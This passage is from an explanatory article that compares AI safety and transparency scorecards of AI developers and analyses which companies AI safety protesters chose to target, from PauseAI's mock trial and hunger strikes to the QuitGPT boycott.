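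Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is too small to matter, but the two companies are much further apart in the AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own focus on written commitments. Meta's policy described threats and monitoring in more detail, while Google DeepMind's left more to the company's discretion. The researchers' assessment gave no credit for Google DeepMind's safety research, which helped the company in the Index.

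SaferAI's scores are based on companies' promises, so they are a poor guide to conduct if companies don't keep them. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because SaferAI graded its May 2025 policy and in February 2026 the company weakened its pledge to pause. SaferAI also has a possible conflict of interest because it helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third, with 24%.

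Anthropic leads both scorecards, but they are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation of its lead. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence for its safety frameworks domain, although its own panel decides the grades.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford University (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), measures openness rather than safety. It scores 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information, including their training data, energy use and policies for users. IBM scored 95, far above the average of about 40. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in the middle group, and xAI and the image generator Midjourney tied for last with 14.

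IBM's high score shows that openness can be very different from safety at the frontier. IBM sells modest models to businesses and has less to hide about how it builds them. A company could also score well by fully describing a dangerous model. Openness helps outsiders find problems, but the index doesn't measure whether anyone fixes them.

The effort a company puts into reporting also affects its score. In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Wan and colleagues found that the seven companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than the six whose reports Stanford's researchers had to write, including Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic still disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did, plus some things OpenAI didn't. One of the researchers moved to Google in October 2025, after the team had finished scoring.

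Mistral's score fell the most, from 55 to 18, and Meta's fell from 60 to 31 (Stanford University, 2025). The researchers had changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, which explains part of each fall. But Anthropic lost only 5 points and Google 6 under the same changes, so Meta and Mistral had probably become more secretive as well.

Stanford and SaferAI disagree most about xAI. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says xAI shares no information about its models' risks or how it reduces them, but SaferAI gave the company's framework the second-highest score for describing how catastrophes might happen. Both findings can be right, because Stanford looked for information about one product, Grok 3, and SaferAI read a general policy.

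Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* looked beyond AI developers. In August 2026, the non-profit, co-founded by the investor Paul Tudor Jones, checked 1,002 large American companies for nine kinds of disclosure about AI. It found that 498 disclosed none and only Salesforce disclosed all nine. Just 10% had a policy on preventing harm, deception or manipulation, and 14% had one on keeping humans in charge.

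This review included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent company, but the published summary gives no scores for them. The review also counts employee training and community investment, which have little to do with controlling advanced AI, and a company could publish all nine disclosures without explaining how it would keep control of a more powerful model. Just Capital surveyed 1,000 adults at the same time. Of those who supported a pause, 20% most wanted it to address AI safety, loss of control or harm.

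### Whom protesters chose

Protests over AI safety have been small. PauseAI, a group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for governments to halt the development of more powerful systems. In June 2025 it staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, and Business Insider put the crowd at about 60.

PauseAI accused Google of breaking a promise made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, where Google and other developers agreed to be open about how they assessed risks and what part outsiders played. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. It published one a few weeks later, which critics said revealed too little about outside testing. Google maintained that it had kept its commitments.

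In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a roughly month-long hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. He demanded that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began another hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi stopped after about a week and Sheremet after about two. They wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say he would stop releasing more advanced models if the other leading companies did the same. The three men attracted international coverage, so a protest's turnout is a poor measure of the attention it gets.

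Stop AI, a more confrontational group that Reichstadter helped found, concentrated on OpenAI. Its members repeatedly blocked the doors of the company's San Francisco office, and police arrested several of them. The group wants a permanent ban on AI that matches human abilities, so it objects to what OpenAI is trying to build, whatever safety promises the company makes.

The largest campaign against OpenAI was QuitGPT, a boycott that had little to do with losing control of AI. Early in 2026, it urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions because OpenAI's president had donated to a pro-Trump group and immigration authorities were using a tool built on OpenAI's technology. The boycott grew rapidly at the end of February, when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

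Organisers claimed that more than a million people had joined. TechCrunch reported more independent data from the research firm Sensor Tower, which showed that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day. This confirms a real reaction, but a percentage rise doesn't show how many people left or whether they came back. ChatGPT was still far ahead of Claude in Verasight's June survey.

On 28 February, PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. The organisers called it the largest protest of its kind so far, and MIT Technology Review put attendance at a couple of hundred people. A similar number marched in San Francisco in March, from Anthropic's office to those of OpenAI and xAI. Two thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast, but only a few hundred people joined these marches, which fits the issue's low salience.

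### Whether promises attract protest

Safety campaigners protest most against the companies with the highest grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the top three, were the targets of the hunger strikes, the blockades and PauseAI's mock trial. DeepSeek and Mistral failed the Index, but no comparably prominent campaign focused on them. The best-known protests against xAI were about air pollution from its data centre in Memphis.

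One explanation is that campaigners choose companies they can accuse of hypocrisy. PauseAI's case against Google DeepMind fits this well, since the group could compare a signed commitment with what Google did. Campaigners cannot make that comparison with a company that has promised nothing, and its executives may not care about being called unsafe.

But other companies broke clearer promises. Mistral and Z.ai also promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that neither had, and the Future of Life Institute found the same in 2026. Google published its framework and was a few weeks late with one report. If broken promises were the main reason for protests, Mistral's office in Paris would have been at least as good a target as Google DeepMind's in London.

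Campaigners seem to care more about which companies are closest to building the AI they fear. Stopping OpenAI might delay superintelligence, but stopping Mistral would have little effect. Location also matters, because the main protest groups have supporters in San Francisco and London, where the leading companies have offices, and protesting outside DeepSeek in China would be far riskier.

Companies' promises seem to influence what campaigners ask for more than which companies they ask. The San Francisco march in March started outside Anthropic's office, a few weeks after the company weakened its pledge to pause. But the marchers asked all three companies to commit to pausing if the others did, including xAI, which had made no similar pledge.
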